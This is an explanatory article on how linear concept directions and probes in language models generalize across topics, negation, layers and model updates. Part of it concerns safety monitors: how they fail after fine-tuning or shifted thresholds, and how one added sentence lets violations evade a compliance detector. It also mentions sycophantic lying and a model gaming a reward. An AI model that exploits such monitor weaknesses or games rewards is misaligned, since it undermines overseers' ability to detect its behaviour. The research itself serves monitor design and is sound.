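# Generalization of Contrastive Concept Directions Across Contexts, Languages and Models

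## What a concept direction is and how its generalization is tested

A contrastive concept direction is a vector inside a language model that stands for a concept, such as truth or harmfulness. Researchers compute it by comparing the model's internal state on examples that show the concept with its state on examples that do not. They use the direction to detect the concept in new text, or to push the model's behaviour toward it. This appeals to people who build safety monitors, because checking for deception or harmful requests this way adds very little compute. But both uses assume that the vector still stands for the same concept on other subjects, in other languages, and after the developer has trained the model further. How well directions generalize in these ways varies a good deal from case to case.

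### Activations and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for each possible next token.

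Layers also move information between tokens, so the activation at a full stop can carry information about the whole sentence before it. Marks and Tegmark (2023) showed this in *The Geometry of Truth* by swapping activations in LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. They gave it a prompt ending with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Swaps at the statement's last word and punctuation moved the model's output toward "true", even though those tokens are identical in the two prompts.

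Treating a concept as a direction rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes concepts as vectors and combines them by addition. In the version set out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), each concept has a vector $c_i$, and the activation is their sum:

$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

If that were exactly right, and the vector for "true" were the same in every sentence, generalization would come free.

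The idea predates today's models. In word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". How well this regularity held depended on the test. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), GloVe embeddings solved 75% of such analogies on one benchmark but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

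The strong form of the hypothesis, that models represent every feature as a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is hard to refute because its defenders can say that any feature that fails was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating every claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one distribution of inputs. Results can also depend heavily on how the feature is defined. In OthelloGPT, a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, linear classifiers that sorted the discs into black and white were right 62–75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours".

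To explain why directions appear, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that, in a simplified setting, the next-token objective and the biases of gradient descent together favour linear encoding. As Lee and colleagues point out, this argument covers only the last layer. In practice, directions tend to work best in middle layers, and the theory does not guarantee that those directions will carry over to new data, so this has to be tested experimentally.

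### From a stimulus set to a direction

Extraction starts with a stimulus set, a collection of contrasting prompts or statements. Marks and Tegmark built one called *cities* by filling a single template, "The city of [city] is in [country]", with right and wrong countries. They ran the model on each statement, recorded the activation at the closing full stop (at layer 15 for LLaMA-2-13B) and subtracted one average from the other:

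$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ is the average activation over the true statements, $\mu^{-}$ is the average over the false ones, and the vector $\theta$ is the difference in means. Whatever the two groups share, such as the English language and the sentence frame, appears in both averages and cancels. Everything that differs on average between the groups remains. This includes truth, but also any confound, a feature that correlates with the concept in the stimulus set but is not the concept. For instance, true statements in *cities* are also more probable strings of text, and subtraction cannot separate truth from probability.

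*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the field of that name, pairs up stimuli, subtracts the model's activations within each pair, and takes the first principal component of the differences, the axis along which they vary most. Logistic regression can also give a direction. It fits a weight to each dimension of the activations so that the weighted sum predicts the label as well as possible, and these weights are the direction. A linear classifier of this kind is called a probe. These methods don't need much data. Zou and colleagues typically found 5 to 128 examples enough.

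The methods can disagree even without a confound. Suppose the directions for truth and sentence length are not at right angles. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference from length, which helps it classify this dataset but moves the vector off the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data and the same activation covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in both classes, logistic regression returns $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, where $\theta$ is the difference in means. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales down the directions in which activations vary widely within each class.

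### Reading and steering

Reading a concept direction means projecting an activation $h$ onto it, $s = \theta^{\top}h$, and using the score $s$ as a measure of how strongly the concept is present. A cutoff turns the score into a yes-or-no classification, and accuracy is the share of classifications that are correct. AUROC, which needs no cutoff, is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 means the negative example usually scores higher. For example, if three true statements score 5, 4 and 1 and three false ones score 3, 0 and −1, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

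Adding 10 to every score leaves the AUROC at 0.89. But if the cutoff was 2, every statement now counts as true, and accuracy drops from four in six to three in six. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found the same effect in real models. They set the cutoff for probes that detect harmful prompts so that 1% of harmless prompts would be flagged, then replaced the underlying model with an updated one. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC did not move by more than 0.0058 in any of them. Resetting the cutoff using stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase. So a drop in accuracy may come from the cutoff alone, even when the direction is as good as before.

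Steering means changing activations along the direction while the model runs, usually by adding a multiple of it, $h + \lambda\theta$. Its effect has to be measured by the change in the model's behaviour, because the addition itself changes the score by $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, whatever the model goes on to write. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, give the model a question with two possible answers, one of which shows the trait they are steering toward. They record how far the logit (the model's raw output score) for that answer exceeds the logit for the other, at seven values of $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, compare the likelihoods of two continuations, such as "is" and "are" after a singular subject.

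A direction that classifies statements well can still be poor at steering a model. Marks and Tegmark extracted directions from the *cities* dataset and added them to LLaMA-2-13B's activations while the model judged statements about the meaning of Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The difference-in-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction 0.13, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. On LLaMA-2-70B the scores were nearly equal (0.58 and 0.55), so the size of the gap depends on the model.

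Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give a mathematical reason why reading and steering directions can differ. A difference in means is a displacement between two points in activation space, while probe weights convert a point into a score. Stretching one dimension of the space tenfold makes the displacement along it ten times larger, but the probe's weight on that dimension must shrink to a tenth to give the same score. The two are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length, but the angle between them depends on the choice of coordinates.

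A probe may find information that the model does not use. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows an OLMo-3 7B model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's recall of information from its prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while the accuracy of refitted probes showed no trend. This suggests that output can get worse for reasons a probe does not detect, though it does not prove that the encoded information stayed constant.

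### What can change between extraction and use

An environment is one context from which data is drawn. Karlekar and colleagues treat extraction as a problem of generalizing from some environments to others, which may differ in features such as prompt style, sentence template, source dataset, language or domain. A direction extracted from *cities* might be tested on a new topic (vocabulary instead of geography) or a new format (a chat message instead of a bare sentence). The statement might also be in French or come thousands of tokens into a conversation. In all these cases the model stays the same but the input is out of distribution, meaning it comes from a different environment than the stimulus set.

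Fine-tuning (further training on new data) changes the model. The activations usually keep the same number of dimensions, so the old vector still fits, but the updated model may use those dimensions differently. A different model's activations may not have the same number of dimensions as the vector. Testing the vector then requires first learning a map from one activation space to the other.

### A frozen direction beside a refitted probe

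The basic test compares a frozen direction with a fresh probe. The experimenter extracts the direction once and applies it unchanged to the new data or model. They also train a probe on labelled examples from the new setting, and score both on held-out examples. The frozen direction's score matters in practice because, as *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) notes, operators often train a monitor once and leave it fixed while the model changes. The fresh probe's score shows whether the information can still be read in the new setting.

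Lee and colleagues propose that a model linearly represents a feature in a given setting if some set of weights predicts the feature there within a tolerated error. A probe refitted in a new setting tests whether such weights exist. Testing a frozen direction is stricter, because the weights from the old setting must be among those that work in the new one. Marks and Tegmark compared their transfer results with a logistic regression fitted to the test dataset, which served as a rough ceiling. Tan and colleagues make a similar comparison for steering by dividing the effect of the old vector in a new prompt setting by the effect of a vector extracted there.

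If both work, the direction has transferred, and a monitor built on it can stay in use once someone has checked the cutoff. A direction can transfer even when the model's behaviour changes drastically. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to judge whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules, using a reward that gave credit for one of the verdicts without requiring proof. For some reward values, the model came to give that verdict on nearly every problem where that verdict was wrong. A linear probe fitted before the training could still recover the right answer from the activations.

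If a refitted probe works where the old vector fails, the information is still present but the old vector no longer detects it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze safety probes for two open models and then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights. The probes' AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. In a sample of 42 cases, retraining the probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the drop.

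The same pattern appears when only the input changes. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested truth probes on sycophantic lying, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Frozen probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55, while probes trained on the sycophantic data exceeded 0.95. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every one of them, so the model did have a general truth direction, which training on narrower data had not identified. A refitted probe's high score may be due to a confound in the new data.

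If neither works, the model may not encode the concept along a direction in the new setting, but simpler explanations should be ruled out first. The layer may be wrong, or the feature may be poorly defined, as with the black and white discs in Othello. The model may also have had too little training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tests truth probes, each with a million labels, across checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, and their error falls from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.105 at the end of the second stage of pre-training. Finally, there may be too few new labels, which can even make the refitted probe do worse than the frozen direction. That would otherwise be surprising, because refitting could have returned the old weights.

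## Why a direction that works on one dataset can fail on another

A frozen direction usually does badly on new data for one of three reasons. It may have picked up a confound that accompanied the concept in the stimulus set but doesn't in the new data. The model may encode the concept differently in the new environment. Or the direction may still rank the examples correctly, but their scores have shifted, so the old threshold is in the wrong place. An operator can fix this last problem by resetting the threshold, without changing the direction. Searching for one direction that holds across environments helps against confounds, but as Karlekar and colleagues point out, it discards any part of the concept's encoding that varies between environments.

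### The transfer formula

Suppose that the activations of positive and negative test examples follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with means $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$. Both classes have the same covariance matrix $S$, which describes how activations vary within a class. Let $d = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$ be the mean difference in the test data, and let $w$ be a direction extracted somewhere else. Projecting onto $w$ gives every example a score. The average scores of the two classes differ by $w \cdot d$, and within each class the scores have variance $w^{\top}Sw$. The separation is the gap measured in standard deviations:

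$$z(w) = \frac{w \cdot d}{\sqrt{w^{\top} S w}}$$

The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is itself Gaussian, with mean $w \cdot d$ and variance $2w^{\top}Sw$. AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z(w)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. This is a textbook result, which Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) apply to transfer between datasets in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. The training data enter only through $w$. Everything else comes from the test data.

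In a small example, activations have two dimensions, one for the concept and one for a confound, and $S$ is the identity matrix, so the two vary independently and by the same amount. In the stimulus set the classes differ by 1 in the concept and by 2 in the confound, so the difference in means is $w = (1, 2)$. On data from the same environment, $d$ is also $(1, 2)$, so $w \cdot d = 5$ and $\sqrt{w^{\top}w} = \sqrt{5}$, which gives a separation of 2.24 and an AUROC of $\Phi(1.58) \approx 0.94$. The separation falls to 0.45 if the confound disappears, making $d = (1, 0)$, and to −1.34 if the confound reverses, making $d = (1, -2)$.

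| Test environment | Mean difference $d$ | AUROC of $w = (1, 2)$ | AUROC of the pure concept direction $(1, 0)$ | AUROC of the best refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the stimulus set | (1, 2) | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Confound disappears | (1, 0) | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Confound reverses | (1, −2) | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

The confounded direction beats the pure one by a wide margin in the original environment, so a researcher who picks the best direction on held-out examples from there will pick the confounded one. The refitted probe is also unreliable, because it reaches 0.94 on the reversed data by using the confound again with the opposite sign, while the concept alone supports only 0.76.

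### Confounds and scores below 0.5

An AUROC of 0.17 means that the direction separates the classes fairly well but puts them in the wrong order. Flipping its sign would give 0.83, whereas a direction with no information would give 0.5. In the formula, the order is reversed exactly when $w \cdot d$ is negative. Flipping the sign doesn't solve the problem, because the flipped direction would score only 0.06 in the original environment. A useless direction can also score below 0.5 by chance in a small sample. With 20 examples in each class, its AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.09.

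Ying and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the user expected false statements and true ones counted as lies. A probe trained on this data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, most likely because it had partly learned whether a statement is true, with the labels reversed.

Karlekar and colleagues ran an experiment close to the worked example. They extracted a direction for grammatical number (singular or plural subjects) from data in which 95% of singular subjects appeared in simple phrases and 95% of plural subjects appeared in phrases with a relative clause. The difference in means classified 93.3% of test examples correctly when this correlation held, 50.0% when they removed it and 6.0% when they reversed it. A classifier that used only sentence structure would score 95%, 50% and 5%. The direction had therefore picked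 up almost nothing but the confound, as it did in all three models they tested.

Nor is this unusual. *Probing the Probes (2025)* reports that linear classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but are not causally necessary for it. One reason lies in how training chooses the weights. When several sets of weights separate the examples, logistic regression with a light penalty on weight size settles on the smallest ones. A feature that varies widely needs only a small weight to move the score a long way, so it is cheap to use. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. They show that the penalty amounts to

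$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along its $k$-th principal axis, and $v_k$ is the weight the probe gives that axis once it has been rescaled to unit variance.

They demonstrate the effect on synthetic data with one true feature and one confound. The confound has five times the scale and agrees with the label 90% of the time. Logistic regression relies on the confound and uses noise to fit the exceptions. A difference in means would do no better, since it would weight the confound four times as heavily as the true feature. They propose whitening the activations before fitting, which rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. With fewer noise dimensions than training examples, this brings accuracy close to perfect even when the confound no longer predicts the label. But whitening works there because the true feature predicts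 the label better than the confound. In the two-dimensional example above, the confound is the better predictor, and a probe fitted after whitening would still point along $(1, 2)$.

A direction can transfer well and still rely on a confound, because all the test sets may share it. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested difference-in-means directions meant to detect whether a case breaks a written rule. Across 20 regulatory domains, a direction from one domain worked nearly as well on the others, with an average AUROC of 0.943 compared with 0.952 on its own domain. Yet deleting the rule from the input, or replacing it with another, did not significantly lower detection in any domain. When one compliant-sounding sentence was added at the end of the text, the direction missed 72.4% of the violations it had previously detected. The direction seems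 to respond to text that sounds like a violation, whatever the rule.

### When the model encodes the concept differently

Even a direction with no confound can fail. Take the pure concept direction $(1, 0)$ from the worked example, and suppose that in a new environment the model's vector for the concept has turned by 60 degrees but kept its length. The separation falls from 1 to 0.5, and the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64. The confounded direction scored almost the same, 0.62, when its confound disappeared, and in both cases a refitted probe gets 0.76. Comparing a frozen direction with a refitted probe therefore shows that usable information remains, but not why the old direction fails. To find out, a researcher has to extract the direction again from data in which the suspected confound varies independently of the concept, which repairs a confounded direction but doesn't help if the concept's vector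 has turned.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness (2026)* studies probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The probes partly separated correct from incorrect answers when their training and test data came from the same distribution. The separation weakened when the training data left out the test dataset, and largely disappeared when the training data came from a different kind of task. Probes trained on each dataset separately still worked. The paper concludes that the relation between activations and correctness changes from one dataset to another, especially where answers are long. That may well be right, but the results would look much the same if the probes had learned a different confound on each dataset.

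A change in formatting alone can make a direction fail. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection (2026)*, frozen probes for a perturbation injected into networks with random weights were 20.6–28.9% accurate on new numbered text, but 11.1–12.2% accurate on the same text without the numbering.

### When only the threshold has moved

The transfer formula contains the difference between the class means, but not the means themselves. A uniform shift, such as adding 10 to every score in the earlier example, can therefore lower accuracy without changing the AUROC.

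Sadhu and colleagues tested their compliance directions by setting a threshold that flagged 5% of the harmless cases in one domain and applying it in the others. The median false alarm rate was 7%, but it reached at least 26–31% in the worst 5% of domain pairs. The ranking held up much better, with an AUROC of at least 0.79 for every pair of domains. Only the subject matter changed in these tests, whereas Shire and Kim's false alarms, described earlier, came from updating the model.

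### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

The obvious way to ask whether two directions agree is to compute the cosine of the angle between them. Mahalanobis cosine similarity adjusts this for how the test data vary:

$$\cos_S(u, v) = \frac{u^{\top} S v}{\sqrt{u^{\top} S u}\,\sqrt{v^{\top} S v}}$$

This quantity is the correlation between the scores on $u$ and the scores on $v$ for the examples of one class.

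Its link to transfer comes from comparing $w$ with the best probe for the test data. The direction with the largest separation is $S^{-1}d$, known as Fisher's linear discriminant, and its separation is $z_{\max} = \sqrt{d^{\top}S^{-1}d}$. Putting $v = S^{-1}d$ into the definition turns $w^{\top}Sv$ into $w \cdot d$ and $v^{\top}Sv$ into $z_{\max}^2$. This leaves

$$\cos_S(w, S^{-1}d) = \frac{w \cdot d}{\sqrt{w^{\top}Sw}\; z_{\max}} = \frac{z(w)}{z_{\max}}$$

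A transferred probe's separation therefore equals its similarity to the best probe times the best possible separation. With the reversed confound, for instance, the similarity is −0.6 and the best possible separation is 2.24, which gives the −1.34 found earlier.

The identity helps interpret published scores. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) train probes to tell whether a video-language model has already been shown the footage it needs to answer a question. On ActivityNet, one family of videos, a probe trained on the other families had an AUROC of 0.653, against 0.764 for a probe trained on ActivityNet itself. They describe this as retaining 85% of the score, but a probe that performs at chance scores 0.5 and would retain 65% by the same measure. Using the identity to convert AUROC to separation shows a drop from 1.02 to 0.55. If the probe trained on ActivityNet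 is close to the best one, the similarity is only about 0.55.

Ordinary cosine can differ greatly from Mahalanobis cosine when activations vary mostly along a few dimensions. Suppose the test data have a standard deviation of 1 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second. The probes $(1, 10)$ and $(-1, 10)$ have an ordinary cosine of 0.98 because both have their largest component in the second dimension. But the data barely vary along that dimension, so differences in the scores come mostly from the first, where the probes have opposite signs. Their Mahalanobis cosine is therefore −0.98. Ordinary cosine can also be near zero for two probes that give nearly identical scores, if they differ in thousands of dimensions where the data barely vary. In the data of Ying and colleagues, the activations have 8,192 dimensions but fewer than 100 effective ones. Most pairs of truth probes had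 an ordinary cosine near zero, including one pair that transferred with an AUROC of 0.99 and another with an AUROC of only 0.60.

Ying and colleagues define the similarity with the covariance of all the test examples from both classes, instead of the within-class $S$. For balanced classes that matrix is $S + \tfrac{1}{4}dd^{\top}$. The similarity is then no longer exactly $z(w)/z_{\max}$, but its relation to AUROC is nearly linear when $z_{\max}$ is large, and it closely tracks the measured transfer of truth probes. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte attribute this to AUROC and this version of the similarity leveling off at a similar rate as the separation grows. The law holds less well if the reference direction is a difference in means, which may be far from the best probe.

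Either version needs labelled test data to estimate $d$ and the covariance, so it can explain a failure but not predict one on unlabelled data. The estimates can also be unreliable. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte report $z_{\max}$ between 88 and 478 for truth datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, though a separation of 3.3 is enough for an AUROC of 0.99. Some of these datasets have only a few hundred to 1,500 examples for 8,192 dimensions, so the estimated variance is close to zero in many directions, and dividing by it probably inflates $z_{\max}$.

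The best probe is also tuned to one dataset's covariance, so it can fail on another dataset even without confounds. It tilts to cancel interference from other features, as Marks and Tegmark describe for truth probes, and that tilt can be wrong for the next dataset. For example, let the difference in means be $d = (1, 0)$, and let the two dimensions have a correlation of 0.8 within each class. The best probe, $(1, -0.8)$, subtracts the interference and has an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.76 for the difference in means. If the correlation is −0.8 in the next dataset, the same subtraction adds interference, and the probe's AUROC drops to 0.66 while the difference in means stays at 0.76.

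### What the formula leaves out

The AUROC formula still holds when the two classes have different covariances, provided $S$ is replaced by their average. But AUROC is then a poorer guide to errors at any particular threshold. For example, when the negative class has the wider spread, more of its examples score above a high cutoff than the average covariance would imply. The formula also requires the scores to be roughly Gaussian, though the activations need not be. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found that most of their probes' scores met this condition closely enough.

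Nonlinear encoding is a more serious gap. If positive examples lie on a ring around the negative ones, the two class means coincide, so $d = 0$ and the formula gives 0.5 for every direction. A classifier that measured distance from the centre would still separate the two classes. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail? (2026)* covers a milder case, where activations lie on a curved surface. A straight line between two points on the surface is shorter than the path along it, which limits how well any linear probe can tell the points apart.

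The formula also can't predict the effect of steering, because it has no term for what the model does with an activation. In the grammatical-number experiment of Karlekar and colleagues, the difference in means classified number correctly in 6.0% of the reversed examples. Steering GPT-2 with that direction at layer 10 still worked on those examples and made the verb form for the opposite number about three times as likely as the correct one. On the examples where the direction classified number with 93.3% accuracy, the correct form remained 1.68 times as likely as the other after steering. In Gemma-2B, the direction was also 6.0% accurate on the reversed examples, but steering failed and the correct form remained about ten times as likely as the other.

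## Truth directions across topics, negation and kinds of falsehood

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to judge from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. The network also worked on topics left out of its training data, which suggested that it relied on a general representation of truth. Other researchers soon tested this by adding the word "not" to statements.

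### The dispute over negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA 30B. It was right 69–97% of the time on affirmative statements from held-out topics. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41% for scientific facts and 43–56% for companies, where guessing would give about 50%. Adding negated statements about one of these subjects to the training data raised accuracy on the other to only 53–63%. They concluded that the classifier had probably learned a confound instead of truth.

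A few months later, Marks and Tegmark reported much broader transfer. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on number comparisons (such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the same kind of statement with "smaller than") correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. Negation was still a problem for probes trained only on affirmative city statements, but adding negated city statements to the training data improved accuracy on negated vocabulary statements too.

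They attributed this to confounds that reverse under negation, such as the probability of the text. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" as the most likely country, although that makes the sentence false. The correlation between a statement's log probability and its truth was 0.85 for city statements and −0.63 for their negations. Training on both affirmative and negated statements makes such a confound useless to the probe. This left open whether the model has one truth direction or separate ones for the two kinds of statement.

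### Separating truth from polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions are at work. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let the polarity $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for the dataset. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both polarities. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does so only for affirmative statements, and points the other way for negated ones.

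The product $\tau p$ is 1 whenever the statement would be true with any "not" removed, so it is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". The direction $t_P$ therefore encodes whether the city and the country belong together, while $t_G$ encodes whether the whole sentence is true. Marks and Tegmark had suggested a feature like $t_P$, which they called "close association".

The difference in means is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. Suppose $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 1.5)$, so the affirmative direction is $(1, 1.5)$. With $\mu$ subtracted, the average scores are as follows.

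| Statements | Average activation | Score on the affirmative direction $(1, 1.5)$ | Score on $t_G = (1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | −1 |

The affirmative direction separates affirmative statements more widely than $t_G$ does, but it puts negated ones in the wrong order. In general, the sign of its transfer depends on

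$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

The AUROC on negated statements is below 0.5 if $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, and 0.5 if they are equally long. If $t_G$ is longer, the direction transfers to negated statements.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found a clear reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415, which implies that $t_P$ is about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$ if the two are at right angles.

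Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions in LLaMA3-8B, using equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, and tested on topics left out of training. A classifier built on $t_G$, with adjustments for polarity and sentence length, averaged 93.9% accuracy. Ordinary logistic regression on the same data averaged 94.5%, so on new topics the gain came from the balanced data, not the new estimator. The new classifier did better on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were absent from training (75.1% against 70.2%). *Social Priors* (2026) used the same estimator on Qwen3-32B and reports an AUROC of 1.0 within affirmative and within negated statements.

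An imbalance between affirmative and negated statements may also explain why Levinstein and Herrmann gained so little from adding negations. In one of their two tests, they added 550 negated statements to roughly 16,000 affirmative ones. They also read the model's last few layers, whereas the later studies read earlier ones.

After Bürger and colleagues removed the two directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. They take this as a sign that the model also has features that correlate with truth only within one topic.

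### How the answer depends on the layer

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on affirmative city statements separated true from false held-out statements of the same kind almost perfectly. But at layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0. In the middle layers, probes trained only on affirmative statements worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

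The lengths of the two directions account for the change. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 $t_G$ explained more. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12 of a closely related model, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage of processing. Marks and Tegmark had seen signs of this in LLaMA-2-13B, where city statements and their negations separate in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally in the same direction.

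Poulis and colleagues say that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity. Taken literally, this can't explain an AUROC near 0 on the negated test set. Every statement in that set contains "not", so a probe that only detected the word would score 0.5. To score near 0, a probe must use a feature that depends on the facts, such as whether the city is in the country.

A test on affirmative statements alone would give no reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 7. Adding negated statements is an easy way to distinguish the two layers.

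### Whether small models lack a consistent truth direction

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failures on negation to the model rather than the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics, then tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned 70B model. The kind of probe made almost no difference in the stronger models. Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models have consistent truth directions.

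However, they used only one layer of each model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. This was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 for its instruction-tuned version. Poulis and colleagues found $t_G$ and $t_P$ in balance at about that depth, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should score near 0.5 there, and success on four of six topics is unsurprising. Poulis and colleagues also found strong transfer between affirmative and negated statements in all four models they tested, the smallest of which has about 2 billion parameters.

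Model capability may still matter. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons in LLaMA-2-13B, but in the same direction in the 70B model. However, they also used only one layer per model. Determining whether Llama-2-7B lacks a general truth direction would require searching all its layers.

The probes of Bao and colleagues also carried over to other forms of text. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple factual statements beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", on multiple-choice exam questions and on trivia. On the exam questions, they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on those questions. They were less useful for filtering the model's answers. Of its sampled answers to trivia questions, 55.3% were correct, compared with 64.1% of those the probe accepted. The filter kept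 about 93% of the correct answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones.

### Counting and arithmetic

Transfer between topics is easier than transfer to statements that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." At layer 25, a probe trained on these had an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on the two-city version, which needs no real counting, was almost perfect on its own task but reached only 0.57 on the five-city version. Most of the drop already appeared with lists of three cities.

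Arithmetic gave a similar result. In these tests, the number of steps affected a probe's score more than the subject did. A probe trained on sums with one operation, like "37 + 15 = 52", averaged 0.96 on simple factual statements, their negations and their conjunctions, but did much worse on sums with two operations. A probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

For the five-city lists, the gap between 0.82 and 0.57 means the activations contain usable information that the old direction does not capture. Where even a probe trained on the task does badly, the model may not have computed the answer by the final token. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these items, so their results can't distinguish a failure to encode the answer linearly from a failure to compute it. The harder statements are also longer, which may partly explain the poor results.

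The wording around a statement also affected truth directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements and "Answer:" after them, the truth directions became almost perpendicular to those from bare statements. Ordinary cosine can exaggerate such differences, but transfer from bare statements to this format also fell sharply at some layers. The closing "Answer" seems largely responsible, since the directions stayed close to the originals without it. When both training and test statements were in a question format, transfer from arithmetic to simple facts improved, with an average AUROC of 1.0 from sums with one operation and 0.96 from sums with two.

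### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

All these tests use true or false statements about the world or about numbers. Ying and colleagues compared five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They added two datasets of lies.

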